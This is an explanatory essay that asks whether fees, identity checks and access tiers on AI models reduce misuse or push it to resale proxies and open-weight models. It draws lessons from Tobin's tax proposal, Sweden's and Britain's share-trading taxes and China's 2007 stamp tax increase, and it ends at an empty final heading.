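# Whether fees, identity checks and access tiers reduce AI misuse or move it elsewhere

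## Fees, checks and tiers, and how to tell deterrence from displacement

AI misuse is the use of an AI model to do serious harm to other people, such as breaking into their computers, defrauding them or, in the most extreme cases, working towards a biological weapon. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run software that monitors for them. Many also add friction for users, which means deliberately making a service more expensive, slower, harder or less anonymous to use. Supporters hope that a fee or a passport scan will make misusers give up. The worry is that they will switch to another model, perhaps one that nobody monitors.

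The most familiar kind of friction is a charge per use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At those rates, a request with 10,000 input tokens and a 2,000-token answer costs 16 cents. Someone who sends one such request will hardly notice the price, but 100,000 of them cost $16,000. A price like this mostly pays for computing, and it becomes friction only when someone sets or keeps it to deter people.

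An identity check removes a user's anonymity by requiring a passport or similar document and tying the account to a named person. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Anthropic and OpenAI apply such checks to some of their users, but a resale market in China offers a way around them.

An access tier is a level of service, with its own limits and safeguards, that a provider opens only to users who meet set conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Safeguards in Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, send many questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. If these safeguards hinder their legitimate work, security teams and life scientists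 can apply to Anthropic to be verified and have the safeguards adjusted.

Anthropic justifies the safeguards by pointing to wide-reaching cyberattacks and dangerous bioweapons. Smaller harms, such as fake nude pictures of real people, are also misuse. Getting around a check is not misuse in itself. A programmer who rents someone else's account to write ordinary payroll software breaks the provider's terms but does little harm, so the number of people who get around a barrier is a poor measure of how many misuse AI.

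### Sand in the wheels

Economists were debating deliberate friction long before anyone sold access to AI models. They discussed it as a financial transaction tax, a small tax on each purchase or sale of a security, usually a fraction of one percent of its price. In *A Proposal for Monetary Reform*, the reprint of a 1978 address, Tobin (2003) proposed a similar uniform tax on every conversion of one currency into another. He had raised the idea in lectures in 1972, but it drew little response. He thought money crossed borders so fast that governments could no longer set interest rates to suit their own economies, and he wanted to "throw some sand in the wheels".

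Someone who changes dollars into marks and later changes them back pays a 1% currency tax twice, so the round trip costs 2%. If the money stays abroad for three months, the foreign investment has to return 2 percentage points more than the domestic one to cover the tax, which is 8 points at an annual rate. The required annual advantage falls to 2 points if the money stays for one year and to about 0.2 points if it stays for ten. A flat charge therefore costs most for people who move money back and forth often, and no official has to decide who is a speculator.

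Tobin expected people to try to avoid his currency tax, so he wanted every government to levy the same tax on all currency dealing in its own territory. Britain, for example, would tax a trade in London even if no sterling changed hands. He would also have taxed payments for foreign goods. He disliked putting up even a small barrier to trade, but saw no other way to catch financial deals disguised as purchases. He thought the remaining evasion would also cost the evaders something, and that the tax would still be mostly effective.

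In 1989, Joseph Stiglitz argued for a tax of half a percent to one percent on securities trades. Cipriani, Guarino and Uthemann (2022), in *Financial Transaction Taxes and the Informational Efficiency of Financial Markets*, summarize the reasoning he shared with other advocates, which is that markets contain too many noise traders. These traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to an asset's value, which makes prices more volatile and pushes them away from fundamentals. Because they tend to have short horizons, a small tax would drive them out while barely affecting someone who buys a share to keep for years.

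Entrepreneur's *Reining in the Speculators* retells the story Stiglitz used for his second argument. Some lethargic people have $100 bills lying at their feet and pick them up at their leisure. Then an energetic newcomer starts rushing to grab the bills first. Now everybody has to sprint, and they spend more effort to collect the same money. The story counts against fast trading even when it rests on good information, because getting true news a few minutes early is also a way to run ahead of the others.

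Opponents worry about liquidity, which is how easily people can trade a security quickly without moving its price, and about price efficiency, which is how fully and quickly market prices reflect available information. Well-informed traders buy when a price has dropped too far and sell when it has risen too far, which pushes it back. If a tax deters them, pricing mistakes last longer. Noise traders are useful too, because informed traders need somebody to trade with. *Securities Transaction Taxes and Financial Markets* (Habermeier and Kirilenko, 2001) turns Tobin's image against him, arguing that such taxes throw the sand "into the engine". *Financial Transactions Taxes* (Zuluaga, 2020) reports James Mirrlees's simpler objection that a tax on trades also blocks those that would have left both sides better off, and so keeps assets away from the people who value them most.

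Theory alone does not settle this, because the answer depends on whether informed traders or noise traders give up sooner when trading gets more expensive. Cipriani and colleagues tried to measure this by fitting a model of both groups to 2017 trading in 60 New York shares, then simulating a tax. Noise traders were generally more sensitive to cost, as Stiglitz's side would expect. The simulated tax raised the share of informed trading and brought prices closer to fundamental values for almost all the shares. It also cut trading volume, widened the gap between buying and selling prices, made prices more volatile and lowered overall welfare. For some less liquid shares, it could stop private information from reaching prices at all. These results are simulated, but the taxes that France and Italy introduced in 2012 and 2013 provide a test on real markets.

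The share of activity that is bad also matters. Dávila, an economist at Yale, calculated that the best tax rate for a market in which 30% of trading volume has nothing to do with fundamentals is 0.37%. An AI provider deciding how much friction to add faces a similar but harder problem, because misusers are probably a far smaller share of its traffic than 30%, and nobody has a good estimate of whether a passport scan deters more intruders than security researchers.

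### Where the activity goes

*International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) describes three ways investors can respond when a government taxes their trades. They can trade the same thing somewhere else, as buyers of Swedish shares did in London and as futures traders did when they moved to Osaka and Singapore because of a tax in Tokyo. They can also switch to a substitute that gives them much of what the taxed product gave, or stop trading.

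Substitutes are hard to shut off. An investor can reproduce the gains and losses of holding a share by trading options, which are rights to buy or sell the share later at a set price. Suppose a government that taxes share trades taxes options too. Copying a share for a year takes many option trades, so even a low tax makes it expensive. But an investor who only wants protection against a fall buys one option, and the same low tax leaves that option cheaper than dealing in the share. Campbell and Froot concluded that no set of tax rates makes shares and options cost the same for everyone.

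All of these responses have counterparts in AI. A user who dislikes a check can reach the same model through a resale proxy, which passes customers' requests to the provider under accounts that are not the customers' own. The user can also drop the project or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

A fourth response is to change the time of trading. France passed its tax on share purchases in March 2012 and began to collect it that August. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) shows that investors bought more just before the start date and much less just after it. The lasting effect was far smaller than the drop in August suggests. Similarly, a user who hears that an identity check is coming can open accounts beforehand. A user can also wait for prices to fall. In June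 2026 Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at less than half of what it had charged for the earlier Mythos Preview, so a price that keeps someone out may do so for only a few months.

Deterrence is the part of a fall in an activity that comes from people giving it up, and displacement is the part that reappears in another place, product or time. The displaced share is the fraction of the activity leaving the restricted channel that continues elsewhere. If 100 trades leave a taxed exchange and 70 of them continue abroad, the displaced share is 70%.

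Tobin found it reassuring that evasion costs money, and that holds for a person evading alone, but someone can also build a workaround once and sell it to many customers. Campbell and Froot expected such workarounds to be most common where the taxed activity is large, because the builder can spread the fixed cost over many trades. They also thought that people find more ways around a tax over time, so early measurements will tend to overstate its effect.

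Economists usually report the response to a charge as an elasticity, the percentage change in an activity for each one percent change in its cost. The studies that Campbell and Froot reviewed put the long-run elasticity of share trading at roughly −1 to −1.7, so a 10% rise in trading costs cuts volume by 10 to 17%. Multiplying the percentages this way is accurate only for small changes. Big American investors at the time paid about 30 basis points per trade, and a 0.5% tax would have raised that to 80. With an elasticity of −1, volume would have fallen to 30/80 of its old level, a drop of 62%.

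They trusted these numbers only for rough calculations. One British study initially estimated 37 coefficients from 83 observations, which makes it easy to find patterns that are not there. Governments also cut tax rates when trading fell, so causation ran in both directions. The most important objection for AI is that the studies counted only trading in the taxed market. If people can easily move to an untaxed market, taxed trading can collapse while they trade as much as ever. A provider that measured the effect of a fee from its own logs would make the same mistake. Such a tax must reduce total volume to succeed, but that is not sufficient, since the lost trades may have been the useful ones.

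To separate a measure's effect from other changes at the time, researchers often use a difference-in-differences comparison. They take the change in a group the measure covers and subtract the change over the same period in a similar group it does not cover. The estimate is wrong if the measure also affects the comparison group. Activity that moves from the first group to the second is counted twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. For example, if a tax on some shares moves 10 of every 100 trades to untaxed shares that had the same trading volume, the estimate is a fall of 20 per 100, even though total trading has not changed.

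### When moving is worse than staying

In a hypothetical example, a monitored model receives 1,000 misuse attempts. The provider catches half, so 500 succeed. The provider then adds some friction, and 600 attempts disappear from its service. It still catches half of the remaining 400, so 200 succeed. By the provider's own figures, misuse has fallen by 60%.

However, 250 of those 600 attempts have moved to a channel that nobody monitors, where they all succeed. The benefit of the friction depends on how useful that channel is. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm done by one successful attempt on the original model.

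| Case | Harm on the monitored model | Harm elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the friction | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 250 attempts move, channel equally useful | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| 250 attempts move, channel half as useful | 200 | 125 | 325 |
| 450 attempts move, channel equally useful | 200 | 450 | 650 |

With an equally useful channel, the apparent fall of 60% shrinks to 10%. If 450 attempts move, the friction has made things worse.

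The point at which friction stops helping is easy to work out. Call the catch rate on the original model *c* and its usefulness *u*, and write *c′* and *u′* for the channel elsewhere. Let *L* attempts leave, of which a share *d* carries on. The friction removes *L* × (1 − *c*) × *u* of harm from the original model and adds *d* × *L* × (1 − *c′*) × *u′* elsewhere. The number that left appears on both sides and cancels, so friction reduces harm only while

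*d* < [(1 − *c*) × *u*] / [(1 − *c′*) × *u′*]

If this channel catches 50% of attempts, the other catches none and both are equally useful, up to half of the attempts can move before total harm rises. In the example, 250 of 600 attempts moved, or 42%, which is just under that limit. If 450 had moved, the share would be 75%, well above it. If the other channel is only half as useful, the limit rises to 100%, so friction cannot raise total harm even if everybody moves.

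Under this rule, friction is more likely to increase misuse when the provider monitors well. Suppose the provider catches 90% of attempts, so that only 100 of the 1,000 succeed. The limit then falls to 10%. If friction drives away 600 attempts and 250 of them continue elsewhere unmonitored, total successes rise from 100 to 290, with 40 at the provider and 250 elsewhere. Friction is safest where the provider's monitoring is weak, or where the alternatives are poor or also monitored.

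The rule also treats all attempts as alike, and they probably aren't. Determined and capable people are the most likely to find another route. Suppose the 250 attempts that moved would each do twice the harm of the others. Before the friction, total harm was half of 750 + 500, or 625. Afterwards it is 200 + 500, or 700. Harm has gone up, although the displaced share of attempts is still 42%. The rule should therefore use the displaced share of harm, which a simple count of attempts understates whenever the worst misusers are the ones who move. The rule also leaves out the losses of honest users whom friction puts off, which must be weighed against any reduction in harm.

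In practice, a provider can see that 600 attempts have disappeared but not how many continued elsewhere, since the other channel is assumed to be unmonitored. Share trading is easier to follow because an investor who leaves one exchange usually appears in the records of another.

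## Swedish and British taxes on share trading

From April 1984 to July 1986, an investor who bought shares and later sold them paid a total of 1% in tax in either Sweden or Britain. Britain took all of it from the buyer, while Sweden charged half on the purchase and half on the sale. Sweden then doubled its rate, lost much of its share trading to London and repealed the tax in 1991. Britain halved its rate and kept the tax, which now brings in several billion pounds a year. The outcomes differed partly because of the rates and partly because of what each government chose to tax.

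### Sweden's tax on brokers

Sweden taxed share purchases from 1908 until 1979. In January 1984 it introduced a tax of 50 basis points (0.5%) on each purchase and each sale. Campbell and Froot report that Parliament passed it over the objections of the Finance Ministry and business. Its supporters disliked seeing bright young people earn so much for work that looked unproductive, but they did not object to trading itself. Barr and Sellin, who worked at Sweden's central bank, add in *Throwing sand in the gears* that the government needed money to reduce its deficit, and that the hope of calming the market played little part in the public debate.

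| From | Tax on buying and later selling shares | Tax on buying and later selling bonds |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | 1% | none |
| July 1986 | 2% | none |
| January 1989 | 2% | up to 0.03% |
| April 1990 | 2% | none |
| January 1991 | 1% | none |
| December 1991 | none | none |

Sweden collected the tax from registered Swedish brokerage firms. Anyone making a large trade in Stockholm needed such a firm, as did any foreigner trading with a Swede. People who traded privately without a broker paid nothing on up to 500,000 kronor of trades a year. If an American pension fund bought Ericsson shares through a London broker, no Swedish firm took part and nobody owed Sweden any tax.

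Large American investors learned over a few years to avoid most of the Swedish tax. Campbell and Froot had records of more than two million trades that such institutions made around the world between 1987 and 1992. Until the end of 1990, the full Swedish tax on a purchase and a sale was 200 basis points. The institutions paid an average of 136 basis points in 1987, or 68% of the full rate, and 26 in 1990, or 13%. Brokers' commissions hardly changed over the same period. The institutions had stopped using Swedish brokers, or had moved their trading in Swedish shares to London and New York.

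They also kept trading. Campbell and Froot compared how often these investors turned over their Swedish and American shares, and the ratio changed little in response to the tax. So for this group the displaced share was probably close to 100%. But the records start three years after the tax did, so they cannot show whether the institutions had cut back in 1984.

Data from the Swedish central bank cover trading in a dozen or more large Swedish companies in Stockholm, London and New York. The table shows the percentage of this trading that took place in Stockholm. Swedish companies issued restricted shares, which only Swedes could own, and unrestricted shares, which foreigners held in large numbers.

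| Percentage of trading in Stockholm | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, company average | 61 | 57 | 56 | 52 | 56 |
| Unrestricted shares, company average | 47 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 50 |

Ericsson was the most heavily traded company and the most extreme case. Only 27% of trading in its shares took place in Stockholm in 1988 and 23% in 1989. The figure was 41% in 1992, after the tax was repealed.

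More of the unrestricted shares moved abroad because foreigners could avoid the tax more easily. A Swede who wanted to avoid a Swedish broker had to set up a home or a company abroad and pay three times the round-trip tax on money moved there, which came to 6% at the top rate. Campbell and Froot infer that Swedes tended to trade less while foreigners traded elsewhere. The tax therefore deterred the group that had no cheap way to avoid it and displaced the other.

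Something similar may have happened to companies. Barr and Sellin found that liquidity in Stockholm fell most for shares in small and medium-sized firms. They don't explain why, but foreign dealers had much more reason to make a market in Ericsson than in a small manufacturer. When the government repealed the share tax, it argued that low liquidity was hurting small investors and making it harder for smaller firms to raise money.

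The Stockholm percentages also fell slowly. The tax rate on shares did not change between 1988 and 1990, yet trading kept moving abroad, and the lowest figure came in 1991, after the government had halved the rate. Campbell and Froot think foreign brokers needed time to build up staff and expertise in Swedish shares. That would also explain why trading did not return quickly. The average for all shares recovered four percentage points in 1992, the first full year without the tax.

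The tax was not the only reason Swedish shares were traded outside Stockholm. The central bank's figures begin in 1988, so they include no year before the tax. Sweden was also lifting its controls on moving money across borders, and Barr and Sellin say the move offshore became especially visible after that. Some foreign funds would presumably have traded Ericsson in London even without the tax. The rebound in unrestricted shares, from 40% to 50% in a single year, is better evidence that the tax mattered, because it came immediately after repeal and was largest where foreigners held the shares.

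### The jump of 1986

The main study of the earlier years is Umlauf (1993), *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*. It covers 1980 to 1987, which includes both the introduction of the tax and its doubling. Umlauf found that a large share of trading moved to London when the rate rose to 2% in 1986. Share prices and turnover fell, but volatility, the size of price swings, did not.

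Umlauf's data end where the central bank's begin, and the two are consistent. By 1988, 39% of trading in the large companies took place outside Stockholm. Umlauf observed the jump, and Campbell and Froot observed the slower slide that followed and the partial return. American institutions were still paying two thirds of the tax in 1987, a year after the supposed exodus, but this is compatible with Umlauf's findings because they were only one group of clients and he looked at the whole market. Some investors probably left as soon as the rate doubled, while others took until 1990 to change brokers.

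A tax on share trading would be expected to lower prices, because buyers know that they will be taxed when they sell and that the next buyer will face the same prospect, so each offers a little less. The Stockholm index fell 2.2% on 24 October 1983, when the government announced the tax, and 0.8% on the day in March 1986 when it announced the increase. Prices can move on a single day for other reasons, but both falls agree in direction with Umlauf's result.

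The finding that the tax had no effect on volatility disappointed people who hoped it would calm markets, and later work agreed with it. Barr and Sellin used a model that predicts the size of tomorrow's price swings from the size of recent ones and the tax rate. *The effects of stamp duty on the level and volatility of equity*, a Bank of England paper, reports that neither they nor Umlauf found any effect on the volatility of shares. In *Transaction Taxes and Stock Market Volatility*, Lindgren used eleven years of data from 14 national stock markets and also found no effect, as long as he assumed that volatility rises or falls steadily with the tax rate.

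Barr and Sellin did find weak evidence of calmer prices in six-month Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. In daily data, volatility was significantly lower while the tax applied. But this result assumed that returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and their own tests rejected that assumption because extreme days were far too common.

The Swedish results, at least, are weaker evidence than they seem against Tobin's idea that a small tax steadies prices by driving out short-term traders. A fund that traded Ericsson shares through London still moved their price up and down, so the tax never removed enough traders to test the idea.

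### Why bond trading stayed at home

The tax on bonds grew out of speculative losses. In early 1987 the city of Stockholm disclosed that it had lost 450 million kronor on interest-rate options and futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date), and the insurer Folksam lost 300 million. Stig Malm, who chaired both Folksam and the Swedish Trade Union Council, attacked the money markets and that September proposed a tax to shrink them. The government's official reason for adopting it was to treat bonds and shares alike.

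The tax on bonds and bills took effect on 1 January 1989 at rates that look trivial. Buying and selling a bond with more than five years to run incurred a total tax of 3 basis points. The tax was 1 basis point for a one-year bond and 0.2 basis points for a bill with less than ninety days left, compared with 200 basis points for buying and selling shares.

Bond trading in the first week was nevertheless about 85% below its average in the summer of 1987, before Malm's proposal. Futures trading on bonds and bills was about 98% lower, and options trading almost stopped. Trading in bills, which had the lowest rates, fell by only about 20%. Other causes could have contributed in the eighteen months between, but futures trading fell sharply again in the month the tax began. Much of the earlier decline in futures trading came from anticipation of the tax. Campbell and Froot suggest that traders avoided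 the market because they expected trading to shrink and might not be able to close their positions later. Barr and Sellin report that one of Sweden's two options exchanges had to close, partly because of the lost volume.

The finance ministry had expected the bond tax to raise 1,500 million kronor a year. The tax raised about 50 million a year on average, and 80 million in 1989.

Little of this trading went abroad. Investors moved to Swedish products that did nearly the same job and escaped the tax:

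- Trading picked up in debentures, a type of bond that the tax did not cover.
- Variable-rate notes, whose interest resets every three months, grew quickly because the two sides could trade them directly without a broker.
- Forward-rate agreements took the place of futures. Both fix an interest rate in advance, but a forward is a private contract between two parties. By mid-1989 dealers had lined up its expiry dates with those of the futures it replaced.
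- Swaps, in which two parties exchange fixed for floating interest payments, replaced futures on longer bonds.

Differences in the available alternatives explain how a charge of 3 basis points could empty Sweden's bond market when a charge of 200 only thinned out its share market. An investor who wants to own part of Volvo has no real alternative to a Volvo share, but can easily buy it through another broker. An investor who wants protection against rising interest rates can choose among several contracts that work about equally well. Share traders therefore kept trading the same shares but did so elsewhere, while bond traders stayed in Sweden and switched to other contracts. Campbell and Froot add that nothing prevented people from trading Swedish bonds in London. They think this didn't happen because foreigners were less active in the bond market and because the local alternatives were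 cheaper still.

The 85% fall counts only taxed trades, and Campbell and Froot doubt that total trading in money-market products, including substitutes, fell nearly as much. They don't estimate what share of trading moved to substitutes, and forward contracts between two private parties are hard to count.

The tax on bonds ended on 15 April 1990, after fifteen months. The budget was in balance by then, which made repeal easier. Trading in bonds, bills and the futures on both then rose again, and the interest rate on bonds fell relative to that on bills. This suggests that politicians had some reason to worry that the tax was making government borrowing more expensive. Barr and Sellin call the episode about as close to a controlled experiment as economics gets. That is somewhat overstated, given the end of capital controls and the crash of 1987, but bond trading did dry up and recover close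 to the dates when the tax began and ended.

### Britain's tax on ownership

British stamp duty is in effect a tax on becoming the registered owner of a share in a British company. The name comes from an official stamp; a share transfer had no legal force without it, and buyers had to pay the duty to get it. A French fund that buys shares in a British engineering firm through a broker in Zurich still wants to appear on the register, so it owes the duty just as a buyer in London does. London firms also deal in foreign shares, on which Britain generally charges no tax, so trading in Ericsson shares could move there to avoid the Swedish tax. If Sweden had taxed transfers of Ericsson shares the way Britain taxed transfers of British shares, the trades that moved to London would still have been subject to Swedish tax.

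Britain cut its stamp duty on share purchases from 2% to 1% in April 1984 and to 0.5% in October 1986. Traders had been able to avoid the duty by buying and reselling shares within the same two-week settlement period, so that their names never reached the register. In 1986 the government closed this gap with a stamp duty reserve tax, charged at the same rate on the agreement to buy. For practical reasons, the authorities did not try to collect it on deals between two foreigners.

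The American institutions whose Swedish tax bills had shrunk so quickly paid close to the full 50 basis points on British shares throughout 1987 to 1992. This is the most direct comparison between the two taxes, since the same database covers the same kind of investor in the same years. But the database leaves out depositary receipts and derivatives, the main ways to avoid the British duty, so an institution that switched to them would drop out of the data instead of lowering the average.

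The British duty also seems to have reduced trading instead of just moving it. It made up about half the total cost of trading a British share, roughly doubling it. With an elasticity of −1 to −1.7, that would cut turnover to half its untaxed level or less. As a cruder check, Campbell and Froot compare trading volumes relative to the value of listed companies, and London's 1992 figure was 62% of the American one. New York and London differ in much besides tax, so neither number is precise. But they conclude that total trading responded more to the British duty than to either of the Swedish taxes.

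### Ways around stamp duty

The most popular way around the duty was the American depositary receipt. A bank buys British shares, keeps them in its own name and issues receipts that stand for them, which investors trade. Because the bank remains the registered owner, these trades are not registered and no duty is owed. In the second half of 1992, investors traded £10.5 billion of these receipts in London and £13.8 billion in the United States, together 16% of all trading in British shares and receipts combined.

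The government responded with a triple rate, so moving shares into the name of a bank that issues receipts costs 1.5% instead of 0.5%. The same rate applied to other arrangements that let people trade without changing the share register. Eurotunnel, the company that runs the Channel Tunnel, issued British shares that were registered in the usual way and French shares that belonged to whoever held the certificate. Converting a British share into a French one cost 1.5%.

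The triple rate is charged only once, and later trades of the receipt are free of duty. Three ordinary purchases of a share also cost 1.5% in duty, so the receipt is cheaper if four or more investors buy the same holding in turn. A fund that plans to hold a share for ten years gains nothing from the receipt, but rapid traders benefit, and they are the people Tobin wanted a tax to discourage.

A second way to avoid the duty was to trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Traders paid no duty on futures, and paid it on options only if they used them to buy the shares. In 1992, trading in futures on the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, rose 52%, and trading in options on the index rose 37%. The duty had been 0.5% since 1986, so it is unlikely to explain a sudden jump in 1992, but it did give derivatives a lasting cost advantage. Contracts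 for differences later gave private investors the same advantage. The broker pays the client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the broker any fall. The client never owns the share, so owes no duty.

Exemptions also reduced the tax base. Market makers, the dealers who always stand ready to buy and sell, owed nothing on the shares they dealt in, and neither did registered charities. In 1992 investors traded £216.9 billion of British shares in London, and the duty raised £830 million in the fiscal year 1992–93, or about 0.38% of turnover instead of 0.5%. Sweden's tax raised a smaller share of what it would have raised at its full rate on all trades.

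### Stamp duty since the 1990s

In 1990 the British government planned to abolish stamp duty once the stock exchange had a new electronic settlement system. The system failed in 1993 and the duty stayed in place. The rate is still 0.5%, and revenue has grown about fivefold before adjusting for inflation. Stamp taxes raised £18.2 billion in 2024–25, including £13.9 billion from land and buildings, according to Property Industry Eye's *Sharp rise in stamp duty receipts*. The only other category in HMRC's *UK Stamp Tax statistics* is shares and similar securities, so they raised about £4.3 billion.

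The list of exemptions has grown too. Shares on AIM, London's market for smaller companies, are exempt from the duty. Since 27 November 2025, so are shares in newly listed companies for their first three years. The law firm Weil says in *UK Listing Relief* that the duty generally counts against London when companies choose where to list, and that the British rate is among the highest in the world. City executives welcomed the new relief but would prefer the duty abolished, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Tax Relief for New Stocks Spurs Hope for Permanent Rollback* (2025).

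A company can do more than its investors to avoid British tax on trades in its shares. The 1.5% charge no longer applies to new shares that a company issues directly to a depositary bank or a clearance service, according to the government's *Explanatory note* (2023). A clearance service holds shares for its members and settles trades between them on its own books, and investors pay no duty on those trades, as Macfarlanes' *New UK Securities Transfer Tax* explains. A British company can therefore raise money abroad through such a service, and investors there can trade its shares for years without paying British duty. A company can avoid the tax more simply by incorporating in another country.

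On 13 July 2026 the British government published a draft law that would merge stamp duty and the reserve tax into a single Securities Transfer Tax. The rates would stay at 0.5% and 1.5%, and the government expects to raise the same amount, according to A&O Shearman's *Tax odyssey II* (2026). The draft removes an exemption for paper transfers of up to £1,000, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK publishes draft legislation for new Securities Transfer Tax* (2026). The tax would cover British shares, debt that behaves like shares and some derivative rights over them, but no foreign shares, according to KPMG's *Details of the new Securities Transfer Tax published* (2026). The *Modernisation of stamp taxes on shares Draft Legislation* would also bar registering a transfer without confirmation of the tax. In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government said the new tax would replace the old ones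 by late 2027, according to Investment Week's *Stamp Duty on shares to be replaced by Securities Transfer Tax* (2026).

### Charging the place or the asset

Campbell and Froot attribute the difference between the two countries to which service each tax made more expensive. A share trade uses several services, including matching the buyer with the seller and recording the new owner. Sweden taxed the matching, which brokers in London did just as well, while Britain taxed the recording, which a buyer of the share needs wherever the deal takes place. France chose a design close to Britain's in 2012.

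A tax on the asset itself stops people from avoiding it by moving the same trade elsewhere, but they can still switch to substitutes. Sweden's bond tax fared badly because investors moved from taxed contracts to untaxed ones without leaving the country. Britain's tax on shares did better because close substitutes for shares are harder to create and the government taxed some of them. Even so, Campbell and Froot expected the British duty to weaken as people discovered depositary receipts and derivatives. The rate has since stayed at 0.5% for decades, so the erosion has been slower than they expected.

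The distinction applies fairly directly to AI models. If a developer runs a model only on its own computers, every answer has to come from there, much as every new owner of a British share has to get onto the register. So a check on the model itself applies on every route to it. A check on only one route, such as the developer's own app, resembles the Swedish tax if a cloud company sells the same model without the check. An open-weight model of similar ability is like the forward contracts, and no check on the original model applies to it.

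A proxy that resells AI access resembles a bank that issues depositary receipts, because the provider sees one verified customer just as the share register shows one owner. Britain taxed banks that let clients trade shares among themselves three times as much as banks that only looked after shares. It could do so because these banks operated openly, whereas an AI provider has to find resellers before it can treat them differently.

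## China's tripled stamp tax of 2007

When Sweden taxed bond trades, investors moved to private contracts that are hard to count. In 2007 China tripled its stamp tax on share trades but exempted a substitute that traded on the same two stock exchanges, so researchers could track where investors moved their money much more closely.

Chinese share prices had been booming since 2006. China Daily's *Stamp vision* (2007) put turnover in the first four months of 2007 at 392% in Shanghai and 437% in Shenzhen, so the average share changed hands about four times. Around midnight at the start of 30 May, the Ministry of Finance tripled the stamp tax on share trades from 0.1% to 0.3% for each side, which raised the tax on buying and later selling a share from 0.2% to 0.6%. There had been rumours of an increase, but the new rate applied from the opening of trading that morning, so investors had no chance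 to trade at the old rate after the announcement. A US diplomatic cable, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, describes the target as short-term investors who had been "stir frying" their portfolios.

Warrants, which are tradable rights to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, were the only listed instruments free of the tax. *The Chinese Warrants Bubble* (Pearson, Yang and Zhang, 2019) traces them to 2005, when China began to let managers and state bodies sell shares that they had not been allowed to trade. Other shareholders expected this to push prices down, so the sellers had to compensate them, usually with cash or more shares but in a few cases with warrants. Warrants also appealed to speculators because a buyer could resell them within minutes, while shares had to be held overnight.

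A call warrant gives the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put warrant gives the right to sell one. Five put warrants were trading in May 2007, and the stock market boom had made them nearly worthless. Suppose a put gives the right to sell a share for 5 yuan when the share trades at 15. It would be worth using only if the share lost more than two thirds of its value before the warrant expired.

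### What happened on 30 May

The Shanghai share index fell 6.15% that day and the Shenzhen index 5.78%. The five put warrants rose by an average of 57.6%. A put becomes more valuable when shares fall, but these were so far from paying out that Pearson and colleagues still estimated their value at near zero after the drop. Turnover in the five warrants was 3 to 19 times the previous day's, and about 12 times on average.

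The main study of the episode is *The Whack-a-Mole Game*, by Cai, He and colleagues. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, where one of them works, gives the study's main figures in its business school's *Did a Stamp Duty Hike in China’s Stock Market Turn into Whack-A-Mole*. Trading volume in the five put warrants rose from 28.3 billion yuan before the tax rise to 1,086 billion after it, and their prices increased by 2.4 yuan on average.

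The effect on shares was slower and weaker. Trading on 30 May set a record of more than $35 billion, according to the cable, presumably because so many people were selling. *The impact of the securities transaction tax on the Chinese stock market* (Su and Zheng, 2010) found that average volume in Shenzhen was higher in the 10, 15 and 20 days after the increase than in the equivalent periods before it. Share trading fell over the following year, at least in large companies. But the tax slowed the rise in share prices for only about a month, and the market reached a new high in October.

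About ten days before the tax rose, China's brokerages had also raised their commissions from an average of 12 basis points to 23, apparently in concert. If they charged this on every trade, the total cost of buying and selling a share rose from 44 basis points to 106, with commissions accounting for roughly a third of the increase. The timing still points to the tax, because warrant prices had been fairly stable until 29 May and trading was already heavy when the market opened the next morning.

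### Following the speculators

Cai and colleagues had trading records for nearly 13 million investor accounts from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. Before the tax rise, the average account made 0.23 warrant trades, of which 0.08 were in puts. Afterwards it made 1.49, of which 1.21 were in puts. About 90% of the increase was therefore in puts, the warrants with the least value.

They also counted first-time warrant traders. Before the announcement, about 3,000 people a day were buying their first put warrant. More than 44,000 newcomers entered the warrant market on the first day of the new rate, and about 13,000 a day entered over the next 20 days.

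A falling share market might have drawn people to put warrants even without a tax, since a put pays out when shares fall. To test this, the researchers looked at five other days when share prices fell between December 2005 and June 2008, leaving out the two months around the tax rise. An average of 5,226 new investors entered the put market on those days. That is more than usual but far below the number on 30 May, so part of that day's inflow was probably a reaction to falling prices.

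The new buyers look more like short-term speculators than shareholders insuring against a crash. Pearson and colleagues had separate records of 81,811 investors who traded put warrants through a securities firm with 42 branches. Half of the holdings lasted an hour or less, and three quarters lasted no more than a day. At most 1.26% of those holding a warrant also owned the share it was written on. This was the "stir frying" that the government wanted to stop, and it was now happening in a product the tax did not cover.

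The account data are still an imperfect record of people. Each person in China could have only one brokerage account and had to show a national identity card to open it, but some people collected cards from friends and neighbours and opened accounts in their names. Pearson and colleagues dealt with this by merging accounts that drew on the same pool of money. A count of first-time investors could include an existing speculator using a neighbour's card. The count alone also doesn't show how much each newcomer cut back on shares.

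The two studies differ over which traders mattered most. Cai and colleagues found a large inflow of newcomers and much heavier trading by existing warrant traders. They think the newcomers prompted the existing traders to trade more, because those traders expected to resell at a higher price. In the brokerage records, the newcomers were few compared with the people who had traded put warrants before, and Pearson and colleagues focus on why those people returned.

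Pearson and colleagues found that people who had made money on a warrant were more likely to buy another. They estimated how an investor's chance of returning on a given day depended on the profit or loss from earlier trades, allowing for the time since the last trade and for differences between investors. The link was strong and held both before and after 30 May, but profits became larger that day. Large gains brought people back, their buying raised prices, and the higher prices produced more gains. In a statistical model of warrant prices, the estimate of this returning demand explained the bubble better than turnover and volatility, which earlier research had relied on.

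The 38-fold rise in warrant volume overstates how much speculation moved out of shares. If everyone who left the share market had carried on trading in warrants, warrants would have gained about as much trading as shares lost. But some of the new warrant trading came from people who already traded warrants and were chasing a price jump that the tax had caused. Friction in one market can therefore create activity in another that would not otherwise have taken place anywhere.

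### A worse place to speculate

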